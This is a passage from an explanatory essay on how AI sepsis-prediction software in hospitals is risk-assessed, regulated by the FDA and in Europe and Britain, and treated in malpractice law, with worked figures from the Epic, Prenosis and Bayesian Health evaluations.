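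The last step matters most to a safety engineer. A missing alert does no harm by itself, since before the software arrived there were no alerts at all. The new danger comes from staff relying on it. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider safer design first, then protective measures, then information and training:

| Control | Type | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Show "blood count pending" in place of a low score | Safer design | Staff stop noticing the message |
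| Until the count arrives, alert on fast breathing, low blood pressure or confusion | Protective measure | More false alarms, and no alert for patients without these signs |
| Teach staff that no alert does not rule out sepsis | Information and training | Temporary staff miss the training |

The remaining risk can be estimated as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose the department treats 400 patients with sepsis a year, and 10% of them have no blood count when they need the warning, roughly the share that Wong and colleagues found at Emory in the first hour. If staff recognise 34 of those 40 patients unaided, six go untreated for too long. If the controls catch half of those six, three remain, and somebody has to decide whether three a year is acceptable given the cases the alert catches elsewhere. At Michigan the share was 30%, which would leave nine patients a year even with the same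 controls and the same success rate.

Two further standards address whether the controls work as intended. One of them, IEC 62304, covers the life cycle of medical device software. It requires the manufacturer to write down what the software must do, design and test it in stages, control versions, and investigate problems after release. How much of this is required depends on the software's safety class, which is based on the worst injury the software could contribute to after allowing for safeguards outside it. When assigning the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, whereas an evaluator would estimate how often it fails. The standard sets no minimum accuracy, so a team could follow it perfectly and still build a model that predicts badly.

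IEC 62366-1, the usability standard, requires the manufacturer to describe who will use the device and where, identify which mistakes at the screen could cause harm, and test the riskiest situations with representative users. It uses the term "use error" instead of "user error" because a confusing display may be the cause. For the late blood count, a test might give nurses a patient marked "pending" during a busy simulated shift and record how many check on the patient.

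Bayesian Health, the company behind TREWS, followed both IEC standards in developing a sepsis flag that the FDA cleared in April 2026. In the summary the FDA (2026) released, the company reports that it traced every requirement to a test and confirmed that all its risk controls were effective. It also simulated different rates of missing inputs to see how the scores changed, which is close to the test needed for the late blood count. The summary does not list the hazards or the controls, so readers have to trust the company's claim that the controls were effective.

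### The safety case and who signs it

A safety case brings this work together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It sets out each step, so somebody who disagrees can point to the one that fails. The top claim might be that the alert is acceptably safe for adults in one emergency department at a threshold of 15. Claims about each hazard support it, including that a late blood count will not leave a septic patient unnoticed. Those claims are supported in turn by evidence such as silent-trial results, usability tests and staff training records.

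A known weakness of the method is that people usually write a safety case to get a system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, had missed the dangers. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. A hospital that has already paid for a sepsis alert could easily make the same mistake and assume that the alert is safe.

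England has made safety cases part of how its health service adopts software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. In the case of the late blood count, the supplier can design the "pending" message but does not control the laboratory, so the hospital has to examine that part of the risk itself. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements, a supplier's evidence for a full assessment includes a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, which advises developers, says that completing ISO 14971 does not remove the need for DCB0129.

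A clinical safety officer reviews the risks and gives the clinical sign-off. This officer must be a registered health or care professional, usually a clinician, though NHS England also gives a social worker as an example. In Abbott's terms, engineers may do much of the analysis, but a member of another profession has the authority to accept it.

NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but health and care bodies currently have a duty only to "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. New powers to require compliance came into force in July 2025, and powers to extend that duty to IT suppliers followed in February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions to be made under these powers; the current versions date from 2018. In 11 focus groups in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers wanted the standards to stay compulsory, but said they dealt inadequately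 with AI and that compliance checks were too weak. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a public consultation on changing the standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and the next step is a published response.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Safety engineers think evaluators are wrong to test software apart from the system it runs in. The classic evidence is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported that an older model, the Therac-20, contained one of the same software errors but had separate hardware that blocked the beam, so the error only blew fuses. No test of the code alone could have shown that the error was lethal in one machine and a nuisance in the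 other. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument about AI in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*.

The argument applies readily to sepsis alerts. A false alarm does little harm if a pharmacist can dismiss it in ten seconds, and much more if a protocol turns it into an order for fluids, as nearly happened to Hart's patient in Nevada. Nobody can tell from a model's error rate which of these arrangements a hospital has.

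Evaluators can accept all this and still defend their tests, because outsiders can check a claim if it rests on a number that means the same thing in different places. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 for version 2 at the three health systems where it built the model. Dutta and colleagues tested it at a fourth and got 0.89. Nobody can compare two hospitals' safety cases in this way, since each describes its own wards, staff and laboratory. Comparable tests also exposed the weakness of version 1. A hospital could have written a thorough safety case for that model, citing good displays and well-trained nurses, even though the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance before treatment began. Developers of health chatbots rely on shared tests, including some written by physicians, for similar reasons.

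The reply is good, but published numbers are often less comparable than they look. SepsisFinder, a model from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, has a reported AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.89 for version 2. Dutta and colleagues point out that 9.7% of the patients in the SepsisFinder study had sepsis, against 2.9% in their own, and that SepsisFinder's developers tested it only on past records. Testing both models on the same patients would avoid the first problem, but few buyers can arrange that.

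Each method also supplies what the other lacks. A hazard log needs an estimate of how likely each failure is, and without data that estimate is often a guess. A silent trial could replace some of these guesses, for instance by counting how many septic patients had no blood count when the model scored them. The evaluators, in turn, need someone to tell them which rare failures to look for. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* partly addresses this need by requiring stress tests during the silent stage, such as tests on scans distorted by metal implants. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an English project that has already combined the two methods. Its team ran chest X-ray software in shadow mode and used the findings to prepare a DCB0160 safety case.

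I would rank the evaluator's claim first when a hospital is choosing between two products, and the safety engineer's first when it is deciding whether to switch one on.

### No licence to lose

Neither group of engineers usually needs a licence. American states license engineers, mainly those who offer services to the public, and many exempt people who work for manufacturers. NCEES, the council that writes the licensing exams, introduced one in software engineering in 2013. Only 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings, and the council discontinued it after April 2019. A software engineer can still get a licence through a related field such as computer engineering, but few employers ask for one.

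This affects what engineers can do when they disagree with an employer. Suppose a manager tells a data scientist to raise the alert threshold because nurses are complaining, and the data scientist thinks patients will die as a result. A nurse given a dangerous order can answer that they could lose their licence by obeying it. The data scientist can only object, resign or comply, and the manager can find someone else to change the setting. There is also no professional body that decides who is competent to run a silent trial or analyse a hazard, so a hospital has to judge that itself, perhaps without anyone on staff who can.

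Licensing might not have helped much with sepsis software. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. A general exam would probably not have taught anyone to notice that antibiotic orders were leaking into a sepsis score. Strict licensing could also have kept out some of the critics, since the Michigan team that exposed the problem included people from several fields. The case for licensing rests more on giving engineers the power to refuse than on ensuring their competence.

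England partly fills this gap by requiring clinical safety officers to be registered health professionals. The officer who signs the safety case can lose their registration, even if the engineers behind the analysis have none to lose. But registration doesn't equip a nurse or doctor to judge a gradient-boosted model, and the focus groups worried that officers' skills varied between organisations. NHS England has therefore asked whether experienced health and care staff who are not registered should be able to take the role, with extra training or under supervision. That could bring in people who understand the software better, but they couldn't be struck off a professional register for signing a bad safety case.

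## When does a regulator step in, and what proof does it accept?

England expects a registered professional to sign for the risks of hospital software. The United States has no national equivalent, so the strongest legal check on a sepsis alert there is the FDA, which can keep a medical device off the market. But the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, so it can't tell a nurse when to ignore an alert. State medical boards license and discipline doctors, and could act against a doctor who followed an alert blindly, but they don't test software.

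Decision-support software is hard to place on either side of this line because a company sells it as a product, yet its output resembles advice from a colleague. The Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Coalition, an industry group, formed in 2012 to influence where the FDA drew the line. According to *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023), it proposed that the FDA not regulate software that was transparent enough for doctors to reach their own conclusions. Any mistake would then be the doctor's responsibility and a matter for the state board.

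The proposal uses the same argument to defend physicians' judgement and software companies' products, which makes it effective boundary work in Gieryn's sense. Its weakness is that a board examines one doctor's conduct at a time. If a perfectly transparent model ranked patients badly in 300 hospitals, the boards might see a few doctors who had each misjudged a patient, and nobody would be responsible for noticing that the model was at fault. The FDA rejected the proposal, so the coalition took it to Congress, which exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016.

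The boundary of FDA oversight may become harder to maintain. Federal officials are considering rules for medical devices that use generative AI, but some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

### The four criteria

Software that meets all four of the Act's criteria is not legally a device, so the FDA's device rules do not apply to it. The agency explains how it reads them in the current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A typical sepsis alert would fare roughly as follows:

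| To be exempt, the software must be intended to | A typical sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| 1. Avoid analysing medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment | Passes if it uses separate readings and test results from the record |
| 2. Display, analyse or print medical information | Passes |
| 3. Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | Fails, because it gives one specific answer |
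| 4. Let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software | Fails, because the decision is urgent |

The first criterion depends partly on how often measurements are taken. The FDA treats one blood pressure reading as medical information, but repeated measurements from monitoring equipment as a pattern. One of its examples of a device is software that takes hourly heart rates and oxygen levels from the record and warns staff that a patient is deteriorating. An alert might pass this criterion if it used the readings a nurse takes every four hours, but fail if it used an intensive care monitor's data.

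Under criterion 3, the FDA distinguishes software that offers the doctor options to choose from, such as a ranked list of possible diagnoses, from software that gives a single answer, such as a sepsis flag. The recommendation also has to go to a professional, so software that advises patients directly gets no exemption.

Criterion 4 comes closest to the coalition's idea of transparency. The FDA recommends that vendors explain in plain language what data the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and what information is missing for the patient in question. But the FDA considers no explanation sufficient for an urgent decision, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review it. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert appeared.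 The charge nurse in Nevada who insisted on fluids because the system had flagged Hart's patient may have followed wrong advice because of this bias.

On this reading, Epic's sepsis alerts would not be exempt just because customers can see the full formula, as Epic pointed out in 2021. A nurse with a deteriorating patient has no time to check a weighted sum, let alone the ensemble of decision trees in version 2.

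Congress also allowed the health secretary to bring exempt software back under regulation, after a public comment period, if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse consequences for health.

### The 2022 guidance and two petitions

In guidance issued in September 2022, the FDA rejected the argument that predicting sepsis is different from diagnosing it. Developers had been able to make that argument for almost six years after the Act. The agency considered a risk score for a specific disease to be a specific diagnostic output, so software that gave one failed criterion 3 and remained a device. One of its examples was software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. At the time, MedTech Dive reported, Epic and its rival Cerner both had sepsis tools in use that the FDA had not cleared.

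People mostly reacted according to their interests. Saria, whose company was developing TREWS, told MedTech Dive that more FDA oversight "actually only helps Bayesian's case". A company that expects to pass FDA review benefits if its competitors have to pass it too. Bradley Merrill Thompson, the CDS Coalition's general counsel, objected that the FDA must have "a very low view of healthcare professionals" if it thought software could direct them. Epic declined to comment. Singh, who had less at stake commercially, had already concluded from the Michigan study that clinical software needed more regulatory oversight, according to the University of Michigan.

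The coalition petitioned the FDA on 6 February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. It argued that the agency had gone beyond the exemption Congress wrote, was regulating clinical practice, and would harm patients by discouraging innovation. FDA guidance is not binding, so companies could in principle ignore it and rely on the statute. Thompson told Al-Faruque that the petition would help them do this by showing that they were following their own reading of the law in good faith.

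BioWorld reported that Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, argued in a second petition that the guidance disregarded the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The law firm Ropes & Gray dates the petition to July 2023 and says she claimed that the guidance restricted physicians' professional speech based on its content.

The FDA denied both petitions on 17 January 2025. It told the coalition that Congress had written "recommendations" in the plural, which in its view excluded software that gives a single answer. It also wrote that "innovation is meaningless if there is no assurance" that the new devices are safe and effective. It told Evans that the software's outputs were not protected speech and that the guidance would be lawful even if they were.

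The plural is weak support for such an important rule. Under a general provision of federal law, plural words in a statute include the singular unless the context indicates otherwise, so the FDA must rely mostly on context. Criterion 4 gives it a better argument, because Congress clearly wanted to exempt only software that professionals can check. The free-speech argument is too broad, because it would also cover a blood glucose meter, which gives information to a doctor too. Few people would want the FDA to have no power over an inaccurate meter. The argument is more persuasive for software that only retrieves the relevant page of a treatment guideline, but the Act already exempts much of that software.

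### What the FDA relaxed in 2026

A year later, the FDA gave up part of the position it had defended. It issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026, which its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". It issued a version with minor corrections on 29 January.

The main change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single answer, provided only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software still fails criterion 3, and the agency calls its approach enforcement discretion. The immediate effect for developers is much the same as an exemption, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA can withdraw this discretion. The agency also deleted the 2022 statement that risk scores fail criterion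 3, and it now accepts more general explanations of how an algorithm works.

Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA now reads the exemption more broadly, and they ask whether it has to some extent put innovation before patient safety, since a badly validated risk score can harm patients. Health Law Advisor (2026), a blog from the firm where Thompson practises, notes the irony that the FDA loosened positions it had "staunchly defended" a year before. It also notes that the agency did not ask for public comment, which opponents could use against the revision. The coalition made a similar complaint in 2023, that the 2022 guidance departed from the draft the public had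 commented on.

The revision changed the FDA's reasoning about sepsis alerts more than the result. The FDA's list of devices still includes software that detects "a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. But because the agency now overlooks some failures to meet criterion 3, these alerts remain regulated mostly because they are urgent. The agency would not enforce the rules against a score that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test, but it would if the same score predicted trouble in the next 24 hours.

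At FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff qualified this. They said that an alert or an acute-care setting doesn't automatically make software a device, and that some predictions of harm within 24 hours can meet criterion 4. The deciding factor is whether the professional has time to consider the basis for the recommendation.

Wong and colleagues suggested that hospitals might use version 2's scores to keep a list of patients to watch. A vendor could try to use this by selling a sepsis score only for that purpose and telling the FDA that staff have time to review it. That claim gets weaker the more the vendor promises hospitals speed. At Mass General Brigham, version 2's median warning time was 3.4 hours, and the treatment guidelines call for antibiotics within about an hour once sepsis is probable.

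### The first authorised sepsis score

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. Sepsis prediction software had no such equivalent, so Prenosis, a Chicago company, used the De Novo route for new kinds of device. The FDA authorised its Sepsis ImmunoScore on 2 April 2024. MedTech Dive reported that it was the first AI sepsis tool the agency had authorised, though hospitals were already using others that the agency had not reviewed.

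The ImmunoScore works more like a laboratory test than an alert, because a doctor who suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture can also order the score. The software takes up to 22 inputs, including vital signs and blood tests, and averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees to produce one score, which places the patient in one of four risk categories. It gives no score if it has not received the required results after three and a half hours, which avoids one of the dangers of a late blood count.

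Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. Prenosis tested the software on 746 patients from three hospitals whose data it had not used in development. The AUROC was 0.81, against a goal of 0.75 that the company had set in advance. It also had to show that sepsis became more common from each category to the next:

| Category | Patients | With sepsis within 24 hours |
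|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 (3%) |
| Medium | 157 | 20 (13%) |
| High | 276 | 101 (37%) |
| Very high | 33 | 23 (70%) |

Three physicians read each patient's full record, without seeing the software's score, and decided by majority whether the patient had sepsis. The FDA recommends independent physicians, but these worked at the hospital that had treated the patient, so Prenosis had other physicians review about 70 of the cases again from extracts of the records. They agreed with the original verdict in 97% of those cases. The regulator thus judged the software against the majority opinion of physicians who had the whole record and knew what had later happened to the patient, rather than against the opinion of a single clinician at the bedside.

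The FDA worried about the seven patients with sepsis in the low category because a low score might delay treatment. None of the seven died in hospital, and only one went to intensive care within 24 hours, so the agency accepted that the patients the software underestimated tended to be less ill. Seven patients are too few for this to be very reassuring. Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 already had it when the score came back, so in about two-thirds of these cases the software was helping to recognise sepsis rather than predict it.

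In its authorisation order, FDA (2024) also created a class of devices for predicting or diagnosing sepsis and listed the proof required for every device in it, including later products. The manufacturer must test the software on representative patients whose data it did not use for training, justify how it decided who had sepsis, and report results separately for hospitals and demographic groups. It must also examine what happens when inputs are wrong or missing, supply a hazard analysis, and show that the intended users can interpret the output correctly. After launch, it must keep monitoring the device's performance and report current results to users.

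This list includes the work of both kinds of engineer (the evaluator's performance figures and the hazards the safety engineer identifies) but not the clinicians' test of whether patients do better with the software than without it.

### A missed criterion and a clearance

Bayesian Health could use the simpler 510(k) route for its sepsis flag because the ImmunoScore now existed for comparison. The FDA received the application on 6 March 2025 and cleared the flag on 30 April 2026, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

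The ImmunoScore gives a single result for a patient a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, while Bayesian's software draws on 115 inputs, monitors adults throughout their stay, and can raise a flag when nobody suspects anything. The FDA had explicitly not authorised the ImmunoScore for continuous monitoring or alerts. To be substantially equivalent, however, a new device needs only the same intended use as the earlier one and no technical differences that raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA accepted that the software met this standard. A nurse might disagree, because repeated flags on any patient raise the question of how many interruptions staff can handle, which doesn't arise with a test that a doctor orders once. In the agency's favour, its 2024 order had already allowed for devices with alarms.

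The evidence came from 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. A computer first screened out encounters with no sign of infection and related organ failure, and physicians reviewed the rest to decide who had sepsis and when it began. They also checked a sample of the encounters the computer had screened out. The FDA summary gives these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 185 | 784 | 969 |
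| Not flagged | 48 | 6,715 | 6,763 |
| Total | 233 | 7,499 | 7,732 |

A flag counted as correct only if it came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, so the 48 may include patients whom the device flagged at some other time. The device flagged 79.4% of the encounters with sepsis and left 89.5% of the others unflagged. Of its 1,895 flags, some of them repeats, 221 (11.7%) were correct.

Before the study, Bayesian set a target that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval should exceed 80% for both percentages. The 89.5% met this target, with a lower end of 88.8%. The 79.4% missed it because its interval ran from 74.2% to 84.6%. To pass, the device would have had to flag about 198 of the 233 cases, 13 more than it did. The FDA cleared it anyway, based on what the summary calls "the totality of device performance", including the results for individual flags.

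The summary explains this partly by the difference in patients. Sepsis was present in about 3% of Bayesian's encounters but in 22% of the ImmunoScore patients in the table above, because doctors already suspected it in all of them. If a hospital flagged patients in the ImmunoScore's two highest categories, it would catch 82% of those with sepsis and leave 66% of the others unflagged. With those rates, the test would have a PPV of about 7% if only 3% of patients had sepsis. Bayesian's PPV per encounter is 185 of 969, or about 19%. This comparison makes the finding of equivalence easier to understand, although it favors Bayesian, since many of its patients were easier to rule out than people who have just had a blood culture.

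The decision also has a practical defense. The law requires equivalence to the earlier device, not success against a target the company chose, and a target of 75% might have been just as defensible. If the FDA had refused clearance, hospitals would have kept using sepsis alerts that it had never examined. Jasanoff's account of regulatory science highlights this kind of harm from waiting.

But people set a criterion in advance so that nobody can decide afterwards which results matter. The summary gives no minimum acceptable flag-level result, so a hospital can't tell how badly the device would have had to perform for the FDA to refuse it. A later applicant might reasonably expect the same flexibility. The FDA could have kept the target meaningful by publishing its reasons in more detail or asking for a larger study. With 1,000 cases instead of 233, the same 79.4% would have had an interval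 of about 77% to 82%, which would have been a much clearer failure.

The study also does not show how early the warnings came. According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, company officials call the platform the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. But flags raised up to 24 hours after onset counted as correct. The software's inputs also include medication and procedure orders, which can reveal that a doctor already suspects sepsis, as antibiotic orders did in version 1 of Epic's model. The summary does not separate flags that came before treatment from those that came after.

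The FDA also did not base its decision on deaths prevented; the TREWS mortality results do not appear in the summary. Saria seems to accept the limits of clearance. "I think it's only the floor," she told MedCity News (*How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives*, 2026), adding that a tool that doesn't change what clinicians do won't change outcomes. This limit applies well beyond sepsis. *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a study by Abulibdeh and colleagues of all the AI devices on the FDA's list by December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a prospective trial, and only three to research on deaths, illness or readmissions. They searched a trial registry and a database of publications, so they may have missed some work, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

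### Two PPVs of about 12%

Bayesian's 11.7% is almost the same as the 12% that the Michigan team reported for version 1 of Epic's model in 2021. A reader who saw only these two figures could conclude that the FDA had cleared a product no better than the one critics had condemned. The figures measure different things:

| | Epic version 1 at Michigan | Bayesian's device |
|---|---|---|
| Reported PPV | 12% | 11.7% |
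| Unit | Hospitalisation | Individual flag |
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 7% | 3% |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 79% |
| Specificity | 83% | 89.5% |
| PPV per encounter | 12% | About 19% |
| PPV per encounter if 3% had sepsis | About 6% | About 19% |

The unit of counting affects these figures because one patient can set off several false alerts. Michigan's 12% counts each patient's stay once, however many alerts it produced. Bayesian's figure rises from 11.7% to about 19% when counted the same way.

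Low prevalence also lowers Bayesian's PPV. With the same sensitivity and specificity, version 1's PPV would have dropped to about 6% in a population where 3% had sepsis. PPV doesn't count the patients a system misses. For every 100 patients with sepsis, version 1 alerted on 33 and Bayesian's device flagged 79, so a hospital that chose between them by PPV alone would overlook a difference of 46 patients.

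Some of Bayesian's 46-percentage-point advantage in sensitivity probably comes from differences in how the products were tested. Everyone in the Michigan study was in hospital, while Bayesian's study included easier cases from the emergency department. Bayesian could also count flags raised after sepsis began, and the two teams defined sepsis differently. Still, that is a large gap to explain by testing differences alone. Testing both products on the same patients would show how much of it comes from the software.

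### The status of Epic's model

The FDA has not authorised Epic's sepsis model. In May 2026, 510k Database's *FDA Product Code SAK* listed only two products in the class that the agency created for such software, Prenosis's and Bayesian Health's. This does not prove that Epic is breaking the law, because the FDA's guidance describes functions without naming Epic's product, and Epic could argue that the statute exempts its model. But a model that alerts staff to likely sepsis closely fits the FDA's example of a device.

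Neither the FDA nor Epic has said much in public about this. In 2022, an FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency has "discretion on when to take appropriate risk-based actions". Epic has defended its model's accuracy rather than its legal position. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, a spokesperson responded to criticism of version 1 by saying the updated model had brought "more timely alerts and fewer false positives" at the hospitals using it. A vendor outside the FDA's clearance system only has to release a better version, while the maker of a cleared device must also consider whether the change is large enough to need a new 510(k).

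Version 2 might do reasonably well if Epic applied. In the silent trial at Mass General Brigham, it caught 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases and left 80.7% of other encounters unflagged at a threshold of 9. The trial included so many encounters that the lower bounds of both confidence intervals would be above 80%, so version 2 nominally met the target that Bayesian's device missed. This is only a rough guide, because Dutta and colleagues chose the threshold from the same data, identified sepsis with database queries instead of physician review, and tested a single health system.

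Prenosis locked its algorithm before testing it, so the FDA knew exactly what it was authorising. Epic's version 2 is harder to authorise because Epic advises hospitals to train it on their own patients, which produces a somewhat different model at each site. A predetermined change control plan might help. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan in advance. Epic would have to show that its training procedure reliably produces a safe model, even at small hospitals with few sepsis cases to learn from.

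Local training also makes it less obvious who the manufacturer is. Thompson told MedTech Dive that vendors selling to several institutions would have to comply with the 2022 guidance, but that the guidance did not address tools that hospitals develop and use themselves. Thompson also said the FDA has long made allowance for the practice of medicine. Duke's Sepsis Watch began as an in-house tool. A hospital that retrains Epic's model falls somewhere between a vendor and an in-house developer, because it changes the product without having designed it. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks these systems should not face the rules for commercial devices, but should not go unregulated either.

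### Europe and Britain

The European Union has no equivalent of the Cures Act exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally a device, even if a doctor can see how it reached its answer. The software's risk class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. A sepsis alert would normally need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities designate to check devices before sale. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for such products, but these did not yet apply in late 2026. The European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules, including those for software, in December 2025.

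Great Britain's device regulations, which date from 2002 and derive from older European law, have left much decision-support software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own products compliant. The British regulator has been planning to move more of it into higher classes. England differs more from the United States in what happens after a sale, because DCB0160 calls for the hospital to make its own assessment. If the hospital's laboratory often returns blood counts late, that assessment should reveal the danger, whereas an FDA reviewer has no reason to know about the delays.

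## How do lawyers and courts turn safety into a question of fault?

If a late blood count did contribute to a patient's death, a court might be the first authority outside the hospital to examine it. The court would ask whether somebody owed this patient a duty, failed to meet it, and so caused the injury. The system's average safety would matter only as evidence on those points. A hospital can still be sued over one patient its sepsis alert failed, even if the alert saves 50 lives a year. Nobody has a claim over a bad alert until it hurts someone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) records that staff averted the danger in Hart's case in Nevada. A safety engineer would want to investigate the case, but a malpractice lawyer would have little basis for a claim because the fluids never reached the patient.

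### Three kinds of defendant

In an American negligence case, the patient's side has to show that each part of its claim is more likely true than not. What it must prove, and through which witnesses, depends on whom it sues:

| Defendant | What the patient's side must prove | Main witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor or nurse (malpractice) | Care fell below that of a competent colleague and caused the injury | Clinicians in the same field |
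| Hospital (negligence) | An employee was negligent, or the hospital itself chose, maintained or supervised something carelessly | Clinicians, administrators, staff who run the software |
| Developer (negligence or product liability) | The developer was careless, or a defect in the product caused the injury | Software and design experts |

A hospital is legally responsible for its employees, who usually include the nurses. Many American doctors are independent contractors, and to hold the hospital liable for one of them, a patient generally has to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own. The Doctors Company's *Fourth Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a New Mexico ruling, *Trujillo v. Presbyterian Healthcare Services*, that a suit against a healthcare employer can continue after the plaintiff voluntarily drops the claim against the employee. A family could therefore drop its claim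 against a nurse and still pursue the hospital for poor supervision.

Hospitals also have their own duty to check doctors' competence before letting them practise, and a lawyer could argue that they owe patients a similar check on software. It is unclear whether judges would agree. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a case about jaw implants, the New Mexico Court of Appeals left open how far a hospital must investigate the devices its doctors use. It worried that a hospital repeating the FDA's work would have less data and might draw the wrong conclusions. That worry hardly applies to Epic's model, which the FDA has not authorised and which a hospital can test on its own patients in a silent trial.

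Product liability is stricter on developers because a patient must show only that a defect in the design, manufacture or warnings caused the injury, not that the developer was careless. But judges have hesitated to apply it to software, which is intangible and, when it advises a doctor, resembles a service. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, add that most states also require proof of a reasonable, safer alternative design. A patient harmed in 2021, after version 1 of Epic's model failed to raise an alert, might point to version 2 as that design. But the jury may never see version 2, the evidence a data scientist would find most persuasive. Federal courts generally do not admit improvements made after an injury as proof of a defect, because doing so could discourage companies from making them. A plaintiff can use them only for other purposes, such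 as showing that a better design was feasible if the company denies it.

FDA review does not always protect developers from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the agency's strictest review, blocks state-law claims that challenge a device's safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused to give 510(k) clearance the same effect, because that process focuses on whether a device is equivalent to one already on the market. Bayesian Health's sepsis flag received 510(k) clearance, so the company would probably not be protected from such claims. The Court has not ruled on De Novo devices such as the ImmunoScore.

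### Custom and the tugboats

Most malpractice cases depend on the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent professional in the circumstances. Jurors do not know how a competent doctor responds to a fast pulse, so courts rely on medical professionals for the answer. American courts have traditionally looked to professional custom, which expert witnesses describe. Each side hires its own experts, and the jurors decide whom to believe. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case. English judges start from *Bolam* (1957). *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that *Bolam* protects doctors who follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Lawyers run the proceedings, but physicians keep much of what Abbott calls intellectual jurisdiction.

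A court can nevertheless find a whole trade's custom inadequate. In the classic American example, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a storm off New Jersey sank the barges. Petersen's case brief *The T.J. Hooper* notes that four other tugs in the area had radios, received the storm warnings and anchored safely in Delaware. The radios on the two tugs were private sets that did not work. Only one tug line supplied its crews with radios, so the owner had done what most of the trade did. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway in 1932, because a suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable if maintained, and obviously protective. In the opinion, which Occidental College reproduces, Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

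Judges have rarely been as willing to overrule customary practice in medicine. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a young woman a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Few courts have followed that decision. In England, *Bolitho* (1997) lets judges reject a professional opinion that has no logical basis, and Berz notes that judges have used this power to question doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology.

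Hand's reasoning about tugs without radios gives a patient only a weak argument, for now, against a hospital without a sepsis alert. A working radio plainly helped, whereas the pooled trials of sepsis alerts could not rule out that alerts have no effect on deaths. Mello and Guha expect that failing to adopt such tools could eventually count as a harmful decision. Berz argues that even a system that outperforms doctors statistically creates no duty to use it unless an institution has endorsed it and doctors can find out enough about it to judge when to rely on it. Hand's reasoning works better against hospitals that switch on an alert without testing it locally. A large hospital can run a silent trial, and could not defend skipping it by showing that most other hospitals had done the same.

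### One alert, two lawsuits

Suppose the man in the hip replacement example does have sepsis. An alert appears at three in the morning, the doctor on call dismisses it, and by nine the man is in shock. He dies, and his widow sues the doctor.

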